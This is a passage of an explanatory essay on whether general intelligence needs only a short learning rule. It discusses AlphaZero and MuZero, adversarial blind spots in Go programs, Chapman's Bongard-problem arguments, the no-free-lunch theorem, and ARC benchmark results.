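Two months later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied almost the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The new version, AlphaZero, no longer relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position gives an equivalent one, and it used the same settings for all three games, apart from the amount of random exploration. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

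A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's posts pointed out that AlphaZero's chips could do very roughly 5,000 times as many operations a second as Stockfish's, which is about twelve doublings. If each doubling were worth 20 Elo points to Stockfish, running it that much faster would add about 240 points, enough to score about 80 per cent against the slower version. AlphaZero scored 64 per cent against Stockfish, counting draws as half. The figures are crude, but they show that the chess match is better evidence of how little knowledge the method needs than of how efficiently it uses a computer.

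AlphaZero still needed the rules to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns its own substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. Another takes that list and a possible action and predicts the next list and any immediate reward. A third predicts good moves and the eventual result. The search then runs entirely on these predictions. Training only tests whether the predicted moves, results and rewards are right, so MuZero doesn't need to be able to redraw the board from its list.

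MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record across 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. It used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A more data-efficient version used 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, and its median score was still seven times the human one.

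### Yudkowsky's reading and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the result as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. People had spent centuries developing opening sequences and tactics and teaching them to children, and AlphaGo Zero played better using none of it. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, such accumulated knowledge should have prevented a single laboratory from getting so far ahead with a simple design. In about two years, programs had gone from never coming close to a professional to being far better than all of them, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

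The laboratory's own measurements support him on the importance of architecture. Switching to a newer type of network improved AlphaGo by over 600 Elo points, and combining two networks into one added about 600 more. The results also suggest that much human Go knowledge was sound, since AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, although it later preferred some new variations.

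Hanson replied that computer scientists had been finding simple, general tools for decades. A short program can sort a list far better than any person, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, predicts better than people in many fields. Together, these tools had never produced anything like general intelligence, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of them. In his experience, people solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity. He doubted that finding one last tool would change this.

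This reply is compatible with almost any single success, so it matters what Hanson would have counted against his view. He thought the best evidence would be how complex broad and powerful systems turn out to be. A reader who leaned towards Hanson would have changed their mind if a scientific consensus emerged that the human brain is simple and uniform, or if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* adds that Hanson would be influenced by large, sudden innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and by evidence of important differences in design between human brains and those of other primates.

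Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. He suggested that Hanson's side could fall back on a new assumption, that the wider world contains many facts that even a very fast AI could not learn quickly. He wanted people to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

The sequence from AlphaGo to MuZero fits the second finding. The designers removed human games and hand-made features, then the symmetries of the board, then the rules used in the search, and each program was at least as strong as the one before. Language models later provided a much broader case. But David Wu, who developed KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, started from AlphaZero's method and put some Go knowledge back, including an input that marks stones an opponent can capture with a particular sequence called a ladder. He also had the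 network predict extra things during training, such as who would own each point. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that Wu's changes as a whole made learning several orders of magnitude more efficient than in an earlier program of the same type. A short general rule was enough to produce superhuman play, but specialised additions greatly reduced the computation needed.

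### What the programs were given

AlphaGo Zero started with a perfect simulator of Go, which specified the legal moves, the position each would lead to and who had won at the end. MuZero did not use the simulator in its search, but people still supplied the result or score of each game. All these programs therefore leave open whether a short method could work where nobody can supply a success criterion.

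The simulator also let AlphaGo Zero generate its own training data. The translation program needed millions of sentences from outside, but the rules of Go already determine which moves are good. Anyone with the training program, the rules and a short program for generating random-looking numbers could in principle reproduce AlphaGo Zero's 24 million numbers exactly. Those numbers therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity, like the digits of π. Most subjects, unlike Go, require information from outside. As another commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed, you can't work out facts about China from your own experience if you ignore everything other people have told you.

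Go is also convenient because both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and the program can list every legal move. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method does not directly address games such as poker, where players cannot see each other's cards.

The method also needs a lot of practice. Someone who plays two games a day for 60 years plays about 44,000, and AlphaGo Zero played more than a hundred times as many in its first run. A commenter instead compared the program with all the Go players in history, who by a rough estimate have played a million times as many games. Others replied that counting games is misleading, because serious players learn largely by solving problems and discussing positions. If general intelligence means learning efficiently, the comparison with a single player seems more relevant, though that player also benefits from what earlier players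 discovered.

AlphaZero's designers trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. The generality lies in the learning rule, as it does in the translation program. Separate networks may not be necessary, however. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) reports that a language model with special training in Go scored 89 per cent on a test of predicting Go moves, about the level of professionals, and kept its other abilities. On the same test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model from 2025, scored 34 per cent, and a program at beginner level scored 67 per cent.

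### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues discovered that KataGo misjudges groups that form a ring. They trained an opponent by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo, with access to the outputs of KataGo's network. Training the opponent took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The opponent learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

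The opponent won 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at a strength well above any human's, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs can beat it easily. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the opponent's games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90 per cent of games against a KataGo program online, and even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start when he became the first person to beat KataGo in an official game, in July 2026 (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*).

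Any practical Go program must have some weakness, and an opponent that can study a fixed copy has a large advantage. Legg's proof about predictors relied on a similar advantage. The ring trick is informative because people find the right response easy. It also works against several other Go programs, so the weakness is not just a mistake in KataGo. Other researchers had already trained an opponent that won 65 per cent of games against a copy of AlphaZero using a normal amount of search.

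Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training, and the improved program never lost to the original opponent. After some further training, the opponent again won up to 92 per cent of games, using a slight variation on the same trick. The researchers then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender could usually beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker with less than 5 per cent as much training beat it in 81 per cent of games. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which works quite differently, and it lost to rings as well.

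This leaves self-play as the likely cause. A program that plays only itself rarely sees large rings, and it can learn a way of judging groups that works for the shapes it sees. A program trained to defend against one ring attack often fails against another that looks almost the same to humans. The programs seem to have learned a very large number of patterns that cover normal play, but not the simple general idea of when a group is safe. Tseng and colleagues think robust Go programs may be possible but will probably need significant changes in design. One candidate is training against a varied population of opponents, though it would take more computing.

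The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because KataGo's network does not change while it plays. A person who lost a game to this trick would probably watch for rings in the next one. KataGo can learn about rings only when its developer trains it again, and even after training on thousands of examples, it has learned less about them than a beginner learns from one explanation.

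## Bongard problems and laboratory work in Chapman's argument that there is no general method

AlphaGo Zero's designers defined its problem for it by supplying the board, the legal moves and the winner of each game. David Chapman, a former AI researcher who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s, thinks that working out what the problem is often takes most of the effort. In *Thinking about thinking*, a 2013 essay on his website Meaningness, he concludes that "there is no general method" for figuring things out, and that people need many methods and the judgement to choose among them.

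### Formulating a problem

Chapman was criticising LessWrong, where many contributors saw Bayesian probability as the core of good thinking. Bayes' rule says how to revise the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under the first ÷ probability of the evidence under the second)

Suppose a doctor thinks two causes of an illness are equally likely. If a test result is four times as likely under the first cause, the odds become 4 to 1 in its favor. Chapman accepts this arithmetic and calls it easy. But the doctor must already have thought of both causes and must know that the test is relevant. If the real cause is something else, the calculation divides all the probability between two wrong answers.

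Considering every possible cause isn't practical. Chapman points out that for each grain of sand in the universe, there is a hypothesis that this grain causes manic depression. People's background understanding stops these hypotheses from coming up, so nobody examines and rejects them one at a time.

The terms of the description also matter. "Sadness" probably lumps together several things that a theory of manic depression would have to separate, while a list of every neuron's voltage makes billions of distinctions that don't matter. Chapman thinks a formulation can be more or less useful for a particular job, but never true or false.

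Chapman's best example comes from drug research in the early 1990s. A drug works by fitting into a slot in a protein, so its effect depends on its shape. Chemists were trying to predict the fit from a molecule's bonds, which are a poor guide to its shape. Another group divided space into small cubes and recorded which ones the molecule filled. A grid of 50 cubes each way has 125,000 entries, most of them far from the surface, and a statistical method can easily find accidental patterns in so many numbers. Chapman's colleague Ajay Jain improved the predictions dramatically by instead measuring the distance from a set of fixed points to the nearest part of the molecule's surface.

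### Deciding what matters in a Bongard problem

Chapman later used the term "meta-rationality" for choosing, combining and altering methods to suit a situation. He introduced it in an essay on Meaningness using Bongard problems, puzzles that the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised in the 1960s. Each has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to find a rule that separates the two sets.

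In one problem, every picture shows a shape with a notch in its outline and a tiny blob attached to its edge. The blob sits slightly anticlockwise from the notch in the pictures on the left, and slightly clockwise in those on the right. Most people start by checking whether the shapes are round or angular, how many sides they have and which way the notches point, none of which helps.

Suppose we measure directions in degrees, going anticlockwise. One picture on the left has its notch at 80° and its blob at 100°, and another has its notch at 120° and its blob at 140°. A picture on the right has its notch at 120° and its blob at 100°. It shares its blob's direction with the first picture and its notch's direction with the second, so neither direction alone is enough to sort the pictures. But if we subtract the notch's direction from the blob's, we get +20° for both pictures on the left and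 −20° for the one on the right. The rule that a picture belongs on the left if the difference is positive is short, but it is hard to think of the subtraction. A solver who can measure 30 things about each picture has 435 pairs to compare and 4,060 groups of three, and that assumes the 30 include the directions of the notch and the blob.

Sometimes the solver has to decide what counts as a single object. One of Chapman's problems has four line segments in each picture on the left and five in each on the right. One picture on the right is a letter H, which most people would draw with three lines. The rule works only if a segment ends wherever it meets another line, which cuts each upright of the H in two. In a different puzzle, the right count for the same H would be three.

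### Repairs in the laboratory

Chapman wanted evidence from real technical work as well. For another essay on Meaningness, he studied a training video about the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. The written protocol lists the chemicals to mix and the amount of each. In 49 seconds of the video, the scientist does the following:

1. She adds the first chemical and forgets to tick it off on her worksheet.
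2. She puts a new tip on the same pipette and dips it into the magnesium chloride, then realises that she needs a smaller amount and therefore a different pipette.
3. She ejects the tip, slams the pipette down and picks up a smaller one.
4. While setting the volume on the new pipette, she remembers the missing tick, makes it, and goes back to setting the volume.

None of these corrections is in the protocol. She also keeps the chemicals in a row on the bench, in the order she will need them, so she can see what comes next. Chapman concludes that people don't act by forming a complete plan and then running it like a program. He acknowledges that he studied a single staged video, that being on camera may have made the scientist clumsier, and that he has no formal training in this kind of analysis. He used the first suitable video he found to avoid picking one that favored his argument.

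The example shows that a fixed list of steps isn't enough, but this is much weaker than the claim that there is no general method. The scientist's goal stayed the same, and Chapman says that whether someone has performed PCR correctly is almost always an objective fact. A short rule would cover both of her repairs: compare the bench with what the protocol requires and correct any difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. But the rule doesn't explain how she knows that the size of the pipette matters and the colour of its tip doesn't, which is the same difficulty as in the Bongard problem.

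### Replies from LessWrong

One reader on LessWrong objected that choosing a method is itself a method. A program that tries several algorithms and keeps the best is still an algorithm, so anything true of all algorithms is true of it. Another reader answered that no such program exists for the choices people make, and that people rely on experience and intuition instead.

Chapman had expected the objection. By a "system" he means roughly a set of rules that a person could consciously follow and that would fit in a book weighing less than ten kilograms. He says a human mind may be an algorithm, but probably one far too long and strange to be a system in this sense. Since nobody can yet write that algorithm down, he argues, we have to treat this kind of thinking as unsystematic for now.

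A ten-kilogram book of ordinary paper would have about 2,000 sheets, or 4,000 pages, and at 3,000 characters a page it would hold 12 megabytes. What an adult has learned would not fit. The learning rule for AlphaGo Zero would fit easily, and the useful part of the human genome, which Yudkowsky estimates at 75 megabytes at most, would take about six volumes. So Chapman's limit on length may exclude only the learned content. His other condition excludes more, because nobody could carry out AlphaGo Zero's training by hand in a lifetime. A computer can carry out that training, so this condition limits what people can do with a rule, not what computers can do.

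Other readers complained that Chapman defines rationality too narrowly and then attacks people who don't hold the view he describes. These readers already thought that good reasoning includes asking whether you are solving the right problem. Kenny (2019), who shared the PCR essay on LessWrong in *Doing being rational*, came to think the two sides disagreed mostly about terminology. He was less sure that the essay's lessons carry over to AI, since a machine could keep its checklist in memory.

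In *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander defended Bayesianism as a middle way between treating every statement as simply true or false and refusing to believe anything. Chapman replied in the comments that the word "Bayesian" is nearly vacuous if it just means rational and attentive to evidence. He wanted a definition somewhere between "always apply Bayes' Rule" and "don't be an idiot".

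In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, Yudkowsky compares Bayesian updating to the shortest path through a maze. That path exists even if nobody inside can find it. Someone with a poor memory may do best to keep one hand on the wall, which usually leads to a longer route, and the shortest path lets us say how much room there is to improve on that method. Yudkowsky thinks Bayesian updating similarly sets a limit on how much anyone can learn from evidence, whichever practical method they use. In the exchange that prompted the post, Chapman had said that the real disagreement might be whether an ideal nobody can reach, even in principle, is worth having.

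Yudkowsky is right that a standard can exist without a usable method for meeting it. But the maze has a shortest path only once we have decided to measure distance, and he himself says that a shortest path with stairs isn't the best one for someone in a wheelchair. His argument therefore doesn't refute Chapman's point about formulation.

Defenders of Bayes can also say that the rule is meant only to weigh hypotheses, not to supply them. Chapman would agree, and would add that this makes it a small part of thinking. In theory, Solomonoff's method supplies the hypotheses by considering every possible program, but choosing a practical approximation to it again requires deciding which hypotheses to consider. A short rule other than Bayes' might still exist for proposing good hypotheses.

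### Varying with context and having no short description

Chapman's examples show that the right formulation changes with the situation and the purpose. It doesn't follow that the choice has no short description, because a rule can take the context as an input. Consider how well a shoe fits:

fit(s, f) = −|s − (f + 1)|

s is the inside length of the shoe and f is the length of the foot, both in centimetres. A score of 0 is a perfect fit, and lower scores are worse fits. A 25 cm shoe scores 0 on a 24 cm foot and −5 on a 29 cm foot. No shoe is best for everyone, but a one-line rule gives the best length for every foot, including feet nobody has measured.

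Now suppose that a separate coin toss had determined the right answer in each of a million situations. The answers would almost certainly have no short description. A rule for the right answers is long only if they change irregularly, so we can't infer its length from the fact that they change. Similarly, how interesting a mathematical concept is may depend on the current state of the theory, but that dependence could still be simple.

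Chapman therefore needs the stronger claim that no finite description of the context is enough. In other words, for any list of features, two situations can agree on every feature and still require different answers. For shoes, we would have to add width, then whether the wearer will run or dance, then what the wearer's friends will think, and so on without end. Chapman (2024) comes close to saying this in *Meta-rational practices*, where he writes that there can be no technical manual for meta-rationality, and that the question of what a situation needs may have answers of "unenumerably different sorts".

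Chapman supports the claim with cases in which something unexpected turned out to matter. A model of an epidemic leaves out religious opposition to the countermeasures because nobody could quantify it. One Bongard problem separates stable arrangements of objects from those that would fall over, so a solver who thinks only about geometry will fail. In another, each picture is itself a small Bongard problem. He thinks such a puzzle could require almost any kind of knowledge.

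A finite language can at least express an unlimited number of rules. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) describes how Depeweg and colleagues wrote a grammar for Bongard problems in which a rule both represents a concept and generates new examples of it. Twenty terms can form 3.2 million sequences of five. But a grammar with terms only for shape, size and position couldn't express "would fall over", and somebody had to choose the terms. The standard for a good answer seems easier to write down. According to Quanta Magazine's *Bongard Problems and Scientific Discovery*, a rule must use no arbitrary parameters and each picture must satisfy it independently of the others, among other requirements.

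All these cases show that a particular list was incomplete. Each time, somebody noticed the missing item and could then describe it in a sentence. People may keep finding missing items forever, as Kaarel argues about mathematics, but a short procedure for extending a list can produce an endless one.

Around 1990, Chapman and Leslie Kaelbling wrote a simple procedure of this kind, meant to let a program find out for itself which of its many inputs mattered. For each input, the program used a standard statistical test to check whether what followed was different when the input was on. Suppose the average reward is 8 when a bell rings and 2 when it doesn't, but about 5 whether or not a light is on. The program would use the bell and ignore the light. With some refinements, this worked on problems that earlier methods had failed to solve. However, the program could only choose among the inputs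 it had. If it had lacked a microphone, it could not have discovered that it needed one.

People also have finite brains and finite lives, and they cope with new contexts about as well as anything does. Chapman says that meta-rationality doesn't require computing anything uncomputable. So a finite description of what people do must exist, even if it would have to include their notebooks and colleagues. His examples show at most that good judgement takes a very long description, which nobody can write out and which keeps growing as new situations arise. A short learning rule could still produce that judgement if it were applied to continuing experience.

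### Rules that don't settle their own application

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, believing he is still doing the same thing. The teacher could give a further rule about how to apply the first one, but the pupil could misunderstand that rule too. Wittgenstein concluded that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that 1,002 is correct because of a shared practice that people have trained one another to follow.

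This is a problem for anyone who thinks a written rule contains everything needed to follow it, but less of a problem for a short program, because a computer's circuits produce 1,002 without having to interpret the instructions. Something outside the program still determines what it does, just as AIXI's formula needs a reference computer, but that thing could be simple.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used similar ideas to criticise AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Researchers were trying to give programs common sense by storing facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that a program with a million facts needs a way to pick out the ones relevant at the moment, and that rules for relevance would need further rules about when to apply them. He thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and practised skills make some things stand out to them. Cyc's history fits this criticism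 well. Dreyfus later accepted that part of it doesn't apply to neural networks, since they learn from examples without stored rules. He still doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and a human body, but this objection to learning is weaker than his objection to written rules.

### How AI systems do on Bongard problems

In 2016 Chapman was "pretty sure deep learning would get nowhere with Bongard problems", and said he would be surprised, impressed and excited to be wrong. He also thought the problems might be "human-complete", meaning that a program able to solve them could do anything a person can.

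Chapman was wrong about deep learning. The best models in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) solved 22 of 100 problems, and *Bongard in Wonderland* (2024) reports 31 for a version of Anthropic's Claude. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) used problems 2 to 100 of Bongard's original set. People solve 47 of these on average, and the five best human solvers averaged about 63. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025 with no special rules for Bongard problems, solved 44 by itself and 51 with some help. The model plainly couldn't do everything a person can, so reaching the human average on these puzzles isn't human-complete.

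The help came from a system that separates formulating a rule from applying it. The model proposes twelve rules for each problem and writes short programs to test them on the pictures. For the rule "elongated or compact", for example, the program measures how close each shape is to a circle, and a separate search finds the best dividing line in 15 steps. If no program gets at least 90 per cent of the example pictures right, the model judges the pictures by reasoning in words. Neither way of checking a rule was best throughout, since programs did better on spatial problems and words on more conceptual ones, but one short procedure chose between them.

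The original problems and their answers have been available for decades, so the models may have memorized some of them. Langenfeld and colleagues tested for this by swapping the two sides, and Claude's accuracy hardly changed. But in that task Claude already had the correct rule and only had to sort pictures, so the test can't show whether it was recalling memorized rules when it had to find them itself.

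Newer puzzles made from photographs reduce that worry. In *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (2026), GPT-4.1 sorted new pictures correctly 73 per cent of the time after seeing twelve examples, compared with 91 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. The test covered only 44 problems. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do.

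One problem that Langenfeld and colleagues' system failed depends on whether a triangle is on the inner or the outer side of a curve. The models they tested could recognise triangles and tell inward from outward curves, but the system never proposed the rule that combines the two. *RuleForge* (2026) is a harder test, in which a model has to write a program that draws new pictures obeying the rule it has found.

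## The no-free-lunch theorem, the ARC tests and the claim that all intelligence is specialised

Chapman argued from puzzles and laboratory work that there is no general method. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural network library Keras, appealed to mathematics instead. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he wrote that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence, and that we know this from the no-free-lunch theorem.

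### The theorem and its smallest case

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem in 1997. It concerns a search for a high value among a finite set of points, where an unknown function gives each point its value and the searcher checks one point at a time. Averaged over all possible functions, every search method that never checks the same point twice does equally well.

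In the smallest case there are two points, a and b, and two possible values, 0 and 1. That makes four functions. A searcher who wants to find a 1 can start at either point:

| f(a) | f(b) | Starting at a | Starting at b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never finds a 1 | never finds a 1 |
| 0 | 1 | second look | first look |
| 1 | 0 | first look | second look |
| 1 | 1 | first look | first look |

Either way, the searcher succeeds at the first look for two functions, at the second look for one, and never for one.

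With more points, a searcher can use the values it has seen to decide where to look next, but this doesn't help, because at any unchecked point, half of the functions that fit those values are 0 and half are 1. Learning is impossible for the same reason. If f(a) is 1, f(b) is still as likely to be 0 as 1.

The tie depends on including every function, and a single fact about the world can make one method better than the other. Suppose we know that the value never falls between a and b, which rules out the third row of the table. A search that starts at b now finds a 1 on its first look for two of the three remaining functions, while a search that starts at a does so for only one.

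### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet concluded that we can understand an intelligence only in relation to a specific problem. He saw humans as specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its eight limbs, or survive for more than a few days. He pointed out that children who grow up in the wild cannot learn language later. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces Chollet's summary, which begins "Intelligence is situational". Chollet saw the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, other people and their culture, and he thought that our surroundings, not our brains, currently limit what we can do.

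Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible worlds, while ours belongs to a small and unusually orderly group of them. If a coin has landed heads a million times in a row, we should expect heads again. If we averaged over all possible sequences, tails would be just as likely.

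His main example is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss and 5/6 after four heads in a row. A fixed rule gives 1/2 every time. If a coin lands heads 100 times running, Laplace's rule gives that sequence a probability of 1/101, while the fixed rule gives it less than one in 10³⁰. If the coin instead lands heads 50 times and tails 50 times, Laplace's rule gives the exact sequence about an eighth of the probability that the fixed rule does.

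The two rules give the same average probability over all possible sequences of 100 flips, because each rule's probabilities add up to 1. Laplace's rule gives slightly less probability than the other rule to a vast number of patternless sequences and far more to a few orderly ones, so it predicts better in a world where orderly sequences are common.

Yudkowsky ranks four predictors by how many orderly worlds they can handle. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance works well for one kind of coin. Laplace's rule adapts to a coin with any fixed bias. A person can also see that HTTHTTHTT repeats, whereas Laplace's rule would only learn that a third of the flips are heads. Solomonoff's method would find any pattern that a short enough program can produce.

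Generality therefore comes in degrees, and the no-free-lunch theorem is no objection to generality. But the ranking doesn't show that a single rule can be short, practical and very general. Laplace's rule is short and easy to run but recognises only one kind of pattern, and no computer can run Solomonoff's method. Nobody knows how long a description of the human method would be.

As for the octopus, Yudkowsky suggested that the part of the brain that controls movement might be like the rule that always predicts 73 per cent, or like a Laplace predictor that starts with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. Such a predictor also begins at 73 per cent, but its estimate falls to 13 per cent if the next thousand flips include only 70 heads. A strong inborn expectation can look like a permanent limit if the learner has too little time to overcome it. Yudkowsky also expected that people could learn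 to operate an octopus-like robot from a control desk, since they learn to fly aeroplanes.

He did not accept that feral children show how much of human intelligence is stored in culture. The visual part of the brain also fails to develop properly without light in childhood. Our ancestors always grew up with light and with other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without either.

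The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it "not a promising sign" when someone cites the theorem to show the limits of AI. That seems right, because almost all the functions the theorem averages over are as patternless as a list of coin tosses. The theorem does show that a learner can't beat chance without assuming something about the world, which is also why AIXI needs a reference computer. But those assumptions could be as short as "simple patterns are common", or they could fill a library with details about faces, grammar and falling objects. The theorem is true in either case, so it doesn't help decide whether general intelligence has a short algorithm.

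*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum essay, makes a better attempt to save Chollet's conclusion. It dismisses the existing theorems as uninteresting because nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in every environment. It then suggests that doing well in most environments may also be very hard. Legg's theorem about powerful predictors gives this some support, but it also relies on sequences that nobody will encounter.

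### Intelligence as efficient learning

By 2019 Chollet had put the idea in a more useful form. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. Much simplified, the measure is

intelligence = average over the tasks in scope of [skill × difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

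Difficulty here means how far the task goes beyond what the learner has practised. Suppose two programs start with 2 units of prior knowledge and reach a skill of 1 on a task of difficulty 12. One needs 4 units of experience and scores 12/(2 + 4) = 2, while the other needs 118 units and scores 12/(2 + 118) = 0.1, although it performs the task just as well.

This measure heavily penalises AlphaGo Zero for its 4.9 million practice games, and a chess program for opening moves that a programmer typed in. Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to new places, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

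Chollet's measure avoids the no-free-lunch theorem because it covers only a stated list of tasks, whereas the Legg–Hutter score averages over every computable environment. Chollet accordingly called human intelligence general only in a limited sense, and argued that researchers should compare machines with people. People still have to judge which tasks to list, and a system that learns efficiently on one list may not do so on another.

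### What an ARC puzzle asks for

The same paper introduced a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In one pair of a made-up puzzle, the first grid has a single blue cell, and the second has that whole row in blue. In another pair, a single red cell becomes a red column. A third pair starts with one cell of each colour, and in its second grid the red column runs unbroken through the blue row. The new grid has two blue cells and one red cell, so the answer is two blue rows with a red column drawn over them. The next puzzle would have a different rule, so memorising this solution would not help. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only basic knowledge that people share, such as what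 an object is and how to count.

Two people who tried the private puzzles in the original version scored 97 and 98 per cent, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, often requires the solver to combine several rules. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each of its puzzles, and at least two people solved every one. (This doesn't mean that an average person would solve them all.)

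### From 3 to 96 per cent on ARC-AGI-2

OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In December 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent. A system that repeatedly refined another model's answers reached 54 per cent. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

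ARC Prize also holds a competition in which programs have to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87 per cent on the public leaderboard. In this entry, several copies of a language model write and test programs that might solve the puzzle, and another copy inspects and revises their answers. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

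Many of those choices served to fit a model with 176 billion adjustable numbers onto small machines, so they support the ensemble view less than they seem to. The system's method for tackling a puzzle is easy to describe, and most of the system consists of what the model had already learned.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a much smaller program with no neural network. It searches for the shortest program that accounts for the examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. With almost no learned content, AlexNot scored 13 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, better than o3 had in 2025. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of ordinary computing and cost $0.000035. AlexNot is still far behind systems that learned from huge amounts of data, which suggests that the large models' knowledge helps a great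 deal even on puzzles that supposedly need very little.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the gap between two setups

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its simple turn-based games on a coloured grid come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and even the aim. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

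Frontier models scored under 1 per cent at first. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below that mark. Scores then rose quickly:

| System | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models at launch | March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
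| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 per cent. Mowshowitz gives GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard setup in the article on Astra, and Fable's score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

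A setup, or harness, is the software around a model that determines what it sees and remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew past 175,000 characters. The model could see recent moves and its own brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older record instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

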